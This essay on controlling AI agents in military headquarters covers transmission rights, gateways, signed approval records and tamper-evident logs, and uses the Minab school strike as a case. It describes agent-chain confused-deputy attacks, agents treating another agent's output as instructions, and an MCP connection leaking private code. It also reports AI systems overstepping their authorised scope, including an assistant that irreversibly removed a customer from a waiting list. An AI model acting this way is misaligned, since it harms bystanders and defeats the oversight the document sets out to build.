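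Annett and Giordano (2026) make this objection in *Losing the Loop*, a pair of articles from the US National Defense University. They argue that as AI systems do more filtering and prioritising, the ranking, framing and narrowing of information constrain a person's independent judgement, and the person can turn from a decision-maker into a supervisor. In the second article, they sort systems into five levels of autonomy. At the "advisory" level, where software prioritises options, they expect framing to shape perception before deliberation begins. They also claim that early intelligence and surveillance systems have already narrowed the options people perceived before any human review started, but they give no measurements, so this claim is informed opinion.

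No display is neutral, as the objection says, and this was true before AI. A clerk who sorted the commander's post also influenced her, and even a list sorted by time favours whatever arrived last. But selections differ in how much discretion they involve. "All reports from within two kilometres of the southern road since Monday, newest first" is a rule that a person can state, and software will apply it identically to all 900 reports. "The most relevant reports" leaves the decision to the model. By definition, an agent already needs a recommendation right to put even facts before a decision-maker, which covers part of the problem. A read right alone should let an agent fetch records for the person who asked, using criteria that person can see. When the model judges relevance, the headquarters should treat the result as advice and require a recommendation right.

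Three partial remedies make selection easier to check. The simplest is to log each search: the user's request, the filters the agent applied, the data sets it searched, and how many records it found and displayed. If the agent searched only for reports containing the word "mine", the intelligence officer can see that at once and search again. The log is less helpful when a model has scored each report for relevance, because the log can store the scores but not a dependable reason for them.

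Access to the omitted reports lets the officer check what the search left out. The display could read "20 of 900 shown" and link to the other 880. Few officers will read them all, but they can check a random sample. If 18 of the 880 are important, a sample of ten has about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling ten a day for a week, under the same conditions, would raise that chance to about 77 per cent. Sampling can therefore expose a search that regularly omits important reports, though probably too late for today's convoy. The count must include only reports that the officer may open. If it included restricted ones, she could infer from a rise from 900 to 903 that three secret reports on the southern road had just come in.

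An unranked display leaves out the model's ranking. The software can show three routes on a map with their times, fuel use and exposure to attack, but no total score. It can also shuffle the options for each viewer, so that two officers who discuss them start with different ones. This works well for three routes but badly for 900 reports, because an officer with ten minutes needs them in some order and will read whichever come first.

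Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints, transparent outputs and auditable decision logs. A checkpoint does little to correct the agent's selection of reports if the officer there sees only what the agent chose, so she also needs the search criteria and the omitted reports. Even then, she exercises her own judgement in practice only if she uses this material when time is short.

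## Passing AI results to other systems

Once the logistics officer has checked the comparison of routes, other units need parts of it. The transport company needs the road and departure time, and the neighbouring brigade wants to know whether the bridge is open. An agent that is allowed to read the whole comparison and recommend a route still needs separate permission to send any of it. A mistake on the logistics officer's screen does no harm until he acts on it, but the same mistake in another unit's software may cause trucks to move before anybody notices.

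### What a transmission right specifies

A transmission right has five parts:

transmission right = (agent, output type, destination, permitted use, approval required)

The brigade might give these rights to a messaging agent that has no other job:

| Output type | Destination | Permitted use | Approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted report on a road or bridge | Neighbouring brigade's map | Display only | Release by the engineer officer |
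| Accepted fuel stock figure | Fuel depot's planning program | Forecasting deliveries | Standing approval until 31 March |
| Convoy order | Transport company's dispatch program | Moving the trucks listed in the order | Commander's approval, then release by a staff officer |
| Convoy timetable | Ally's liaison officer | Keeping shared roads clear | Release by the chief of staff after a disclosure check |

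An output that matches no row stays in the workspace. The destination should be one system or post, because a distribution list can gain addresses without anyone granting a new right. The permitted use depends on the recipient's cooperation, so the two headquarters have to agree on it and test it before connecting their systems.

Broad permissions cause trouble when AI results pass to other systems, even when each permission seems reasonable. Many agents reach their tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes an MCP connection to GitHub, where programmers keep code in repositories. Users gave the connection blanket access to their private and public repositories, so a faulty or malicious tool could read from a private repository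 and publish in a public one. A user who had granted "read private" and "write public" separately might have noticed that together they allowed this.

A search can also transmit information. If an agent looks up "load limit southern bridge fuel trucks" in an outside database, whoever runs the database can infer what the brigade is planning. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies co-wrote, lists network egress, meaning data leaving a network, among the actions that may need a person's approval. Outside searches therefore need their own rows in the table.

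### When a result becomes an instruction

A logistics officer who sees "The convoy should divert south" on a screen can question or ignore the suggestion. If the transport company's dispatch program extracts the word "south" and changes the drivers' routes, the same sentence has worked as an order.

A plain fact can have the same effect. The depot's program might send a tanker whenever a battalion's stock falls below 5,000 litres. If a model misreads 14,000 as 1,400, an officer who knows that the battalion refuelled that morning will spot the error, but the program will send the tanker. Before granting a transmission right, the headquarters has to find out what each value can trigger in the receiving system.

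The trigger may also be added later. Clerks at the transport company might read the brigade's road reports for months before an engineer connects the reports to the dispatch program to save typing. The program then does what the clerks used to do, and the brigade may not know, since its own software hasn't changed. If the company had the right only to display the reports, it would have to ask for a new right before connecting them.

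Passing results to a language model adds another difficulty, because the model receives data and instructions as the same kind of text. NSA warns that a downstream agent that blindly trusts another agent's output may treat it as a prompt to carry out. Labels don't solve this, because a label has no effect on a program unless somebody has written a rule for it. That includes the "machine-generated GEOINT" label, which also shows whether software analysed the image or only distributed it, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*.

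The receiving system can limit the damage by restricting each input to display, calculation or action. Display should be the default. The system should never use free text for calculation or action unless a person approves it, because nobody can predict everything a paragraph might cause a model to do.

### A transfer step by step

A transfer of the bridge report or the convoy order can follow six steps.

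1. Software puts the result into a structured format with a separate field for each fact, such as the bridge's grid reference, its load limit in tonnes, the vehicles that may cross and the time of the observation. People accept or approve this version, because turning a paragraph into fields creates a new text.
2. A gateway, which is an ordinary program between the workspace and the outside, looks up the output's status and classification in the headquarters' own records and ignores whatever the agent wrote about them. It stops drafts, and it stops anything too highly classified for the destination.
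3. If the output directs action, the gateway checks that a person with the right authority approved this exact version for this recipient and use, and that the approval is still in force.
4. An authorised person releases the output. The gateway attaches an identification number, an expiry time and a digital signature, a code that lets the recipient confirm who sent the text and that nobody has altered it.
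5. The recipient's system checks the signature, the expiry time and the permitted use. If any check fails, it holds the message for a person.
6. The recipient's system returns an acknowledgement, and the gateway stores it with the record of the transfer.

The gateway has to check status and approval again at the moment of sending, even if it checked them an hour earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an old "allow" decision can stay in effect after the reasons for it no longer apply.

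An acknowledgement should specify what has happened to the order. "Delivered" means that the transport company's computer has received it, while "will comply" means that an officer there has read it and intends to carry it out. A commander who mistakes the first for the second may wait for a convoy that has not left its yard.

Acknowledgements can also get lost. If the depot receives a request for 6,000 litres but its reply never arrives, the gateway will resend the request, and after three attempts the depot may have prepared 18,000 litres. The fix is to make requests idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect. NSA notes that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. The depot's system can implement it by comparing identification numbers, ignoring repeats and resending its reply.

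### Guards between networks

A convoy order may start on a Secret network and end on a transport company's unclassified one. Cross-domain solutions, or guards, control what passes between networks of different classification. Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* quotes a supplier who compares them to a tollgate. The Bell-LaPadula model forbids writing information to a lower classification level, so such transfers require trusted exceptions, including guards.

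In the United States, an NSA office sets filtering requirements for cross-domain solutions and runs the government's programme for testing their security, according to CSIAC (2024), a US defence information centre. The office's strategy, Raise the Bar, applies to all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information and to those for export, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells such devices, states in its *Cross Domain Solution FAQ* that data to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, must cross hardware that allows traffic in only one direction. An acknowledgement then needs a separate return path with its own checks. Without that path, the brigade has to treat the order as unconfirmed until somebody rings the company.

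A guard applies fixed rules to the message in front of it. These limits follow for the bridge case:

| Part of the message | What a guard can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Classification label | The destination may receive material with this label | The label is correct |
| Load limit | The field contains a number between 1 and 100 | The bridge will bear that weight |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this text | The holder read it first |
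| Free text | It contains no listed word and no known malware | The wording doesn't give away an informant |

Guards can test separate fields much more strictly than prose, which is another reason to send structured outputs. The format then has to include enough options to describe the facts accurately. If the only choices for a bridge are "open" and "closed", the engineer officer cannot report that light vehicles may still cross, and she will either mislead the recipient or put that detail in a comment that the guard removes.

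A guard that checks messages one at a time can also miss fuel requests that are sensitive only in combination. Keeping a running total for each destination would help, but someone has to decide in advance which totals are sensitive.

### The confused deputy

A gateway can check everything about an output and still send it for someone who had no right to send it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar failure at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company had given a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, permission to write to a company directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. Users could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and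 it overwrote the billing records.

The compiler acted for two parties, the company and the user, and had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for each file. The company first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

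A chain of agents can repeat the compiler's mistake. Suppose an intelligence clerk is allowed to request road reports but not to send anything to the transport company. She asks a search agent about the southern road and adds that the convoy ought to wait an hour. The search agent passes this to the route agent, which sends the messaging agent a request to notify the company. The messaging agent is allowed to send such notices and the request came from a trusted agent, so it sends the notice and the convoy waits. Each agent used only its own permissions, and the log names the messaging agent as the sender. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar purchasing scenario in which the logs look legitimate and delay detection.

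To prevent this, the clerk's request has to carry her identity, and the gateway has to allow only what the clerk and every agent in the chain are all permitted to do, the same rule that already limits reading. The clerk isn't permitted to send anything to the company, so the notice stays in the workspace. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article from NIST, the US standards institute, mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification under development that would carry authority along such chains and narrow it at each delegation.

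The intersection should apply only to actions the messaging agent takes for the clerk. The agent also writes to the transmission log, which the clerk may not access, just as Hardy's compiler wrote statistics that its users couldn't. If the gateway applied the clerk's rights to everything, the agent couldn't log her request. So the agent has to specify whose authority it is using for each action, and the gateway has to check that claim against a fixed list of the agent's own duties.

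An agent that uses only its own account has a worse problem. Karp, writing on a web-standards mailing list, observes that such a service needs permission to read anything any user might ask for. If the messaging agent served forty officers this way, it would need the rights of all forty, and any officer could use the other officers' rights through it.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, so a headquarters can't assume that careful access lists will protect it as capabilities would. Capabilities control where an output can go but not whether it is correct, so an officer who may send orders to the transport company can still send one with the wrong road number.

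### Official guidance on agents' accounts

The most detailed official advice on such agents is the guidance that CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and its partners released on 1 May. Six agencies from five countries wrote it, and its recommendations are not binding.

| Subject | Recommendation | In the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Non-human accounts | Give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and refuse any agent that is missing from a trusted registry | The route agent and the messaging agent never share an account |
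| Delegated access | Allow no unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who granted what, and never let an agent change its own privileges | The messaging agent's right to notify the depot ends on 31 March |
| Tool permissions | Restrict agents to approved tools and versions, and check authorisation at every request | An update to the map program suspends the agent's access until someone has tested it |
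| Actions with serious effects | Require prior human approval, and let designers or operators decide which actions need it | The agent can't classify a convoy order as routine |

The recommendation on versions matters because a connected tool can change. NSA notes that an MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent, can often gain new functions or data access after a user approves it, without requiring approval again. The joint guidance also recommends separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, which matches the separation between an agent that reads fuel reports and one that sends orders.

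The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Less than two months after they published this advice, the US Department of War announced its Agent Network, whose agents give commanders target options. Options for an attack are sensitive even if, as the department could argue, people still make every decision. A brigade that followed the joint advice closely would let agents send fuel figures but not handle convoy orders.

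NIST is still gathering opinions on how to identify and authorise AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets no requirements. Its authors ask how an agent should prove that it acts on a person's behalf, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. The draft concentrates on agents inside one organisation and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it is little help when an ally's agent requests a convoy timetable. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, offers a summary of the comments and invites more.

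NIST's *Back to the Future* is more definite. It recommends that organisations give agents their own credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them, and stop people from lending agents their passwords. It also favours short-lived tokens that work at only one destination. A token for the fuel depot would then not work at the transport company, and it would expire by the next morning.

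US federal systems also follow NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, which has no supplement for agents yet. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists one planned for single agents and another for groups of agents, but no draft of either as of 20 October 2026. NIST renamed the project that day because a presidential order now requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so anyone searching for the rules has to try both terms.

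### Limits outside the model

Developers can train a model to stay within its permissions, but Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this gives only a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs and the context. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A gateway that holds the only key to the transport company's system will block an unauthorised order whatever the model writes. The gateway can also contain mistakes, but it gives the same result each time for the same input, so testers can find mistakes and confirm the fixes.

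The gateway also has to work with operations that an officer can understand and a program can check, such as "Send a convoy order to the transport company". Christodorescu and colleagues point out that rules about clicks and keystrokes break easily, because the same click can do different things. An agent that operates the map by moving a cursor gives the gateway no such operation to check, so it should have no access to the send button. Connecting agents through MCP doesn't solve the problem, because MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", according to its own documentation, which NSA quotes.

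### Correcting an output after release

At 13:00 the brigade releases an order to use the southern road, and at 13:10 a patrol finds mines there. The commander withdraws the order. The gateway now has to list every system that received it, which it can do only if it logged each transfer. Recipients may have forwarded the order, so each has to pass on the withdrawal and report back.

A withdrawal notice should identify the exact version, give the reason and name any replacement. The recipient's system checks the signature, since a false withdrawal could halt every convoy in the brigade. It then marks its copy as withdrawn and sends anything built on that copy back for review. To correct only a departure time, the brigade sends a complete new version that names the one it replaces. Messages can arrive out of order, so a system that already has version 3 must not replace it with a late-arriving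 version 2.

A withdrawal is an instruction to stop relying on an output, and it doesn't undo what people have already done. Turning round trucks that are on the road requires a new order with its own approval. Some effects can't be reversed. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

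Recipients who are offline are the hardest case. If the transport company loses its connection at 13:05 and regains it at 18:00, it could act on the withdrawn order for 4 hours and 50 minutes after the withdrawal. An expiry time limits this:

time at risk = min(time until reconnection, time until expiry)

If the order expires at 15:00, the time at risk falls to 1 hour and 50 minutes. An earlier expiry would reduce it further, but would also cancel good orders whenever the network failed. The company should therefore not start the move after the order expires, but a convoy already on the road should continue unless it hears otherwise.

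When the company's system reconnects, it must collect all withdrawals before it acts on anything else. Meanwhile, the gateway shows the duty officer which recipients have not acknowledged the notice. If the notice concerns mines on a road, he should radio those recipients straight away.

The same log helps when an agent turns out to be faulty. An Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notice of 24 July recommends mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents, but a halted agent's messages remain in other units' systems. If the route agent has misread load limits since Tuesday, the headquarters must use the log to find everything the agent has contributed to since then, and review or withdraw each item.

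### Release or standing approval

Releasing 200 routine transfers a day at two minutes each takes a headquarters 400 minutes, or most of an officer's shift. The alternative is standing approval, in which an authorised releaser gives software written permission to send one narrow kind of output without a fresh release each time. The releaser is still responsible for every message sent under it.

A release step is worth its cost when

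p × h × c > d

where p is the chance that an output is wrong, h is the share of errors the releaser catches, c is the cost of a wrong transfer and d is the cost of the release. As an illustration, suppose one output in 200 is wrong and the releaser catches half the errors. If a wrong fuel figure takes an hour to sort out, each release saves on average 0.005 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.15 minutes and costs two. If a wrong road number wastes five hours for each of twelve trucks, or 3,600 truck-minutes, each release saves nine.

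Delay can reverse that result. If the twelve trucks sit idle for fifteen minutes while the order waits for a releaser, the brigade loses 180 truck-minutes. But the calculation leaves out mines and ambushes, which are the main reason to check the road. Sending orders well before departure, with a releaser on duty, keeps the check and removes most of the wait.

Releasing everything by hand can also reduce h. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who see too many requests click "allow" to keep work moving. It mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions beforehand, as one way to reduce requests. An officer who reviews 20 important releases a day has more time for each than one who reviews 200 of every kind.

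Standing approval suits the fuel figures because company clerks have already accepted them, the agent forwards them unchanged in a fixed format, and the depot uses them only for forecasting. The approval should still have an expiry date and a daily maximum, and the gateway should hold any figure outside the normal range. An officer can compare a few of the day's messages with their sources.

Machine-generated products that nobody has accepted, like those with the GEOINT label, could go out on similar terms if the standing approval names them explicitly and the recipient's system enters them as drafts for display. A person should still release orders, free text and anything for an ally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency, and a message is seldom reversible once it has left the headquarters'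 network.

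## Recording approval

At 12:50 the chief of staff reads the convoy order and tells the duty officer to go ahead. If a truck hits a mine that afternoon, an investigator will need to know which version he read, whether his delegation covered it and whether anyone had warned him. People remember such details badly, especially after an accident, so the system should store an approval record when he decides. Software can fill in most of the record because it already has the text, the time and the list of sources.

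| Field | Entry in the bridge case | Question it helps to answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Convoy order, version 3 | Did he approve this text or an earlier one? |
| Approver and role | His name, as chief of staff | Who decided, and in which post? |
| Source of authority | Commander's delegation for convoys of up to twelve trucks | Did he have the right to decide this? |
| Time | 12:50, with the clock's possible error | Did he decide before the patrol reported mines? |
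| Permitted use and expiry | One move by the transport company, to start by 16:00 | Could the company still act on it, and could anyone else? |
| Sources and model version shown | Patrol report, load limits and route comparison, with dates, and the route agent's version | What information did he have, and did a faulty model produce any of it? |
| Reviewers' comments | Engineer officer: "Light vehicles only on the bridge" | Who checked the order, and what did they find? |
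| Dissent | Intelligence officer preferred the eastern road | Did anyone object, and on what grounds? |
| Changes made | Logistics officer cut the convoy from 14 trucks to 12 | Which parts came from the AI and which from people? |

The person who disagrees should write the dissent, and the approver should not be able to edit or delete it. The sources field lists what the software displayed to the chief of staff, which may be four of the three hundred documents the agent read. A separate log lists everything the agent read, and the record only needs to point to it.

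If the record includes a reason for the decision, it also has to identify who wrote that reason. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the Maven system uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. If the record doesn't identify Claude as the author of such a justification, a reader could later mistake it for a lawyer's reasoning.

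### One system of record

A system of record is the single authoritative store for a given kind of record. Without one, an investigator has to reconstruct an approval from whatever messages people kept.

In March 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth discussed planned strikes on the Houthis in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that he sent nonpublic information over the app about two to four hours before the strikes. It also found that he and his office had not kept records of his Signal conversations on official business, as the department's records programme requires, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A Pentagon lawyer said that a pressing work and travel schedule after the strikes had kept Hegseth from retaining all the messages, Law & Crime reports. The watchdog called this one instance of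 a department-wide problem, which its *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) addresses.

The case didn't concern AI, but the lawyer's explanation is a good argument for automatic records, because the people who make the most serious decisions often have the least time to copy messages afterwards.

A chat can also be ambiguous, even if everyone saves it. If three orders are attached, "Yes, go" doesn't identify which one the commander meant. Email has the same problem, and each recipient can end up with a different part of the conversation.

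A headquarters needs its own record, separate from the AI supplier's log. The supplier's log is useful evidence of what the model received and produced, but it won't include an approval that someone gave in another application, and it may disappear when the contract ends. A headquarters that uses models from several suppliers, as NATO's can, would have several such logs. A supplier may also have an interest in the outcome of an investigation.

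Other systems should store the approval record's number and look up the record whenever they rely on it. If the map application kept its own copy of the approval status, it could still display "approved" after the commander had withdrawn the approval. When a commander approves an order over the radio, the duty officer records the approval with the times of the conversation and the entry, and the commander confirms the record when she can.

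### Binding an approval to one version

A version number is weak protection because someone can change a file without changing its number. A cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's content, identifies that content. The procedure has five steps.

1. The software puts the order into a fixed format, with every field in a set order, and displays that version to the chief of staff.
2. It computes the hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing one letter gives a completely different result.
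3. The chief of staff approves the order with an identity card that holds a secret key. The card uses the key to compute a digital signature on the hash.
4. The system stores the signature in the approval record. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the card can produce it.
5. Just before the order leaves, the gateway computes the hash again from the outgoing text. If the signature doesn't match the new hash, the approval is void and the order stays where it is.

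The hash has to cover more than the wording, or someone could attach a valid approval to the wrong recipient:

hash = H(text, recipient, permitted use, expiry, record number)

signature = Sign(secret key, hash)

Suppose an order sends 12 trucks down road 2. The trucks leave at 14:00 and the order expires at 16:00. Writing the road, number of trucks, departure hour and expiry hour as one number gives 2121416. Dividing this by 997 leaves a remainder of 797, which serves as a toy hash, and the chief of staff signs 797. At 13:20 a formatting program changes road 2 to road 3, so the number becomes 3121416 and the remainder becomes 806. The gateway blocks the order because 806 does not match the signed 797, so nobody has to spot the change or judge whether it matters.

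A real system couldn't use this toy hash, because adding 997 to a number doesn't change the remainder. Nobody has publicly shown two different texts with the same SHA-256 value.

The rule also voids an approval when someone corrects a spelling mistake. This will irritate people, but an exception for minor changes would require a person or program to decide which changes are minor, and even a one-character change, such as "2" to "3", can alter the meaning. The software can highlight what changed so that a new approval takes a few seconds.

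### The EU rule on payments

Banks in the European Union already follow a rule of this kind when a customer confirms an electronic payment remotely. The rule is called dynamic linking, and Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets out its four requirements. Each has a counterpart in the convoy order.

| Payment rule | Convoy order |
|---|---|
| The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee | The chief of staff sees the road, the trucks, the recipient and the times on one screen |
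| The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee | His signature covers those exact fields |
| The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee | The gateway checks the signature against the outgoing order |
| Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code | Any change to a field voids the approval |

The first requirement is needed because a person cannot tell from a hash what an order says, so the chief of staff has to trust that his card is signing the order on his screen. Faulty or malicious software could display road 2 while the card signs an order for road 3. A separate program should therefore display the signed fields again before release, preferably on a different machine.

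The regulation does not prescribe a technology for the code. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for it, and the European Banking Authority notes that the code need not come from the payer's own device. An army can likewise set the four requirements first and let each headquarters meet them with the equipment it has.

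The European Banking Authority explains that when a company pays thousands of accounts in one batch, the authentication code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. The code might therefore remain valid if money were moved from one payee to another, because neither the total nor the list of payees would change. If a commander approves 24,000 litres of fuel for three battalions, a similar rule could let software halve one battalion's share and give the rest to another. To prevent this, her signature should cover every line of the batch, including the amount for each battalion.

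Dynamic linking protects a decision only after somebody has made it. If a customer is tricked into paying a false invoice, they will confirm the amount they meant to pay, and the code will be valid even though the money goes to the wrong person. In the same way, an officer's approval of a bad route will be valid.

### Single use, wrong clocks and lost connections

An approval for one convoy should work only once. The system has to mark the approval as used in the same operation that hands the order to a gateway. Otherwise, two gateways that checked the approval a second apart could both transmit the order, sending trucks twice. Resending a lost message under the same identification number doesn't count as a second use.

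Expiry times and investigations both depend on clocks, which drift, and an enemy can jam the satellite signals that many systems use to set them. If each clock may be wrong by up to e minutes, two time stamps from different systems establish which event came first only when

difference between time stamps > 2e

If each clock may be off by three minutes, a mine report stamped 12:46 and an approval stamped 12:50 are too close together to put in order. The sources field is better evidence. If it lists the mine report, the system had displayed the report before the chief of staff approved the order. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) calls for time stamps tied to Coordinated Universal Time, which prevents a common error in multinational headquarters, where an ally's log may be an hour ahead.

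A unit without a network connection can still approve orders, because an officer can sign with a card and a local computer can check the signature. The unit's system keeps a log and uploads it on reconnecting. The system of record then stores the time of each decision and the time it received the entry. Before the unit disconnects, the brigade should assign any single-use approval to the unit's gateway and block that approval everywhere else. The record should also include the last time the unit updated its list of delegations. Otherwise, an officer who acted in good faith on a delegation that the commander had revoked an hour earlier might appear to have ignored her.

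### Lost entries and tamper-evident logs

To avoid losing entries, the gateway should store the approval record before sending the order, and hold the order until the system of record confirms that it has stored the entry. NIST requires an alert when logging fails but lets each organisation choose any further response. A headquarters can decide in advance which urgent orders may go out on a signed paper form while the system of record is down. Numbering entries consecutively also helps, because a jump from 411 to 413 shows that one is missing.

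Someone might also alter the log on purpose, perhaps to hide a mistake. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

Changing entry 412 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the value stored in entry 413. An administrator with full control could recompute every later hash, or delete the last ten entries. To expose this, the headquarters can send the latest hash to another headquarters every hour. The administrator could then alter only the entries made since the last transfer without causing a mismatch. The chain reveals tampering but can't restore the original text, so the headquarters also needs a second copy of the log.

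NIST's control AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. One enhancement calls for write-once media, which the hardware prevents anyone from overwriting. Control AU-10, on non-repudiation, requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed a specified action, and lists approving information as an example. One AU-10 enhancement requires organisations to keep the credentials of whoever reviewed or released information, and to attach the reviewer's identity to the information and its label. This also applies to an automated reviewer that is separate from the release function.

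NIST sets separate baselines of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, based on the harm that a failure could cause. AU-9 is in all three baselines, but AU-10 and the cryptographic protection of logs are only in the high-impact one. An unclassified logistics application rated moderate could therefore meet its baseline without signing any approvals. A headquarters that lets such an application move trucks should add AU-10 and cryptographic log protection.

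### What a record proves about the decision

Neither a log entry nor a signature is evidence that an officer read the order he approved. A log entry that someone pressed "approve" proves only that an account sent a command. A signature also ties the command to one card and one text, but it isn't irrefutable proof of who signed, because an officer can lend his card and code to a colleague.

A saved copy of the display is better evidence of what the approver saw. It should show what was visible without scrolling, since a warning at the bottom of a long page may never have appeared on the screen. The system can also log which sources the approver opened. How long they stayed open is only weak evidence that he read them, because he may have been on the telephone.

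The best evidence that an officer thought before approving is something he would have been unlikely to do otherwise. For example, he might have asked the engineer officer about a culvert, reduced the number of trucks, or explained in a sentence why he rejected the eastern road. If every approval required such a sentence, it would soon be useless as evidence, because busy officers would paste in "reviewed and agreed" or have a language model write it. It makes more sense to require a reason only for large or irreversible actions.

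An empty comments field doesn't prove carelessness either. The chief of staff may have spent twenty minutes at the map table with the engineer officer and then approved the order in three seconds. A short note, such as "discussed with engineer officer, 12:30", would prevent an investigator from drawing the wrong conclusion.

### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the missiles were two US Tomahawks and that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation say the United States was responsible, but it has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to establish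 what happened.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017, but US targeting data still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the attack, entered the site into Maven with that classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

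People disagree about how much AI contributed. According to the unnamed officials, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times notes that former military officials also blamed people rather than AI, and Lawfare blames a "deeply flawed" process for selecting targets. These accounts are partly compatible, since the classification was wrong before it reached Maven and staff may still have counted on the software to catch the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that public reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

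In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified that the target was accurate. With complete approval records, the Pentagon could answer both questions.

| Open question | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Did a person or the software put the site on the first-day list? | The author and model version of each draft list, with the changes people made |
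| Did a person verify the target? | The name of whoever accepted the target file, and the sources that person opened |
| How old was the information on the approver's screen? | The saved display, with the date of each image and database entry |
| Was Maven supposed to detect outdated intelligence? | The list of checks that this version performed, shown beside its output |
| Did anyone object? | Reviewers' comments and dissent, including a note of reviews that never took place |

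The model version is especially important because the software has changed since the strike. Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. Testing Maven today would not show what it would have flagged in February.

An intelligence analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s, and US doctrine still treats it as authoritative. But in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as "unable to meet current needs".

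The designated system of record must therefore receive comments made in other tools and put the affected entry back under review. If a driver in the brigade notes on the map that a bridge looks cracked, the system should attach the note to the engineer officer's accepted summary and alert her. An approval record can't correct a false database entry, but a display that showed the date of the underlying imagery might have prompted someone to ask for a newer picture.

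Investigators may already have many of these records on classified systems. Officials told reporters that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon called it ongoing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A House provision would give the Pentagon 30 days after completion to send the report to the armed services committee, so the department would control when the 30 days begin. Congress could avoid this by also requiring the department to preserve the approval records from the day of a strike and show them to cleared committee staff by a fixed date.

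### Retention and its costs

NIST leaves the retention period for audit records to each organisation, in line with its own records rules. The Minab case shows the risk of starting that period when a record is created, because a rule to delete analysts' remarks after five years would have erased the 2019 note before the strike. The period should instead start when someone last relied on the record, and an investigation should suspend deletion.

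Text records need little storage. If a headquarters approves 200 outputs a day and each record is 50 kilobytes, a year's records total about 3.7 gigabytes. Drone video is much larger, so the record can hold the video's hash and location rather than the video itself, provided that the system storing the video keeps it for as long as the record is kept.

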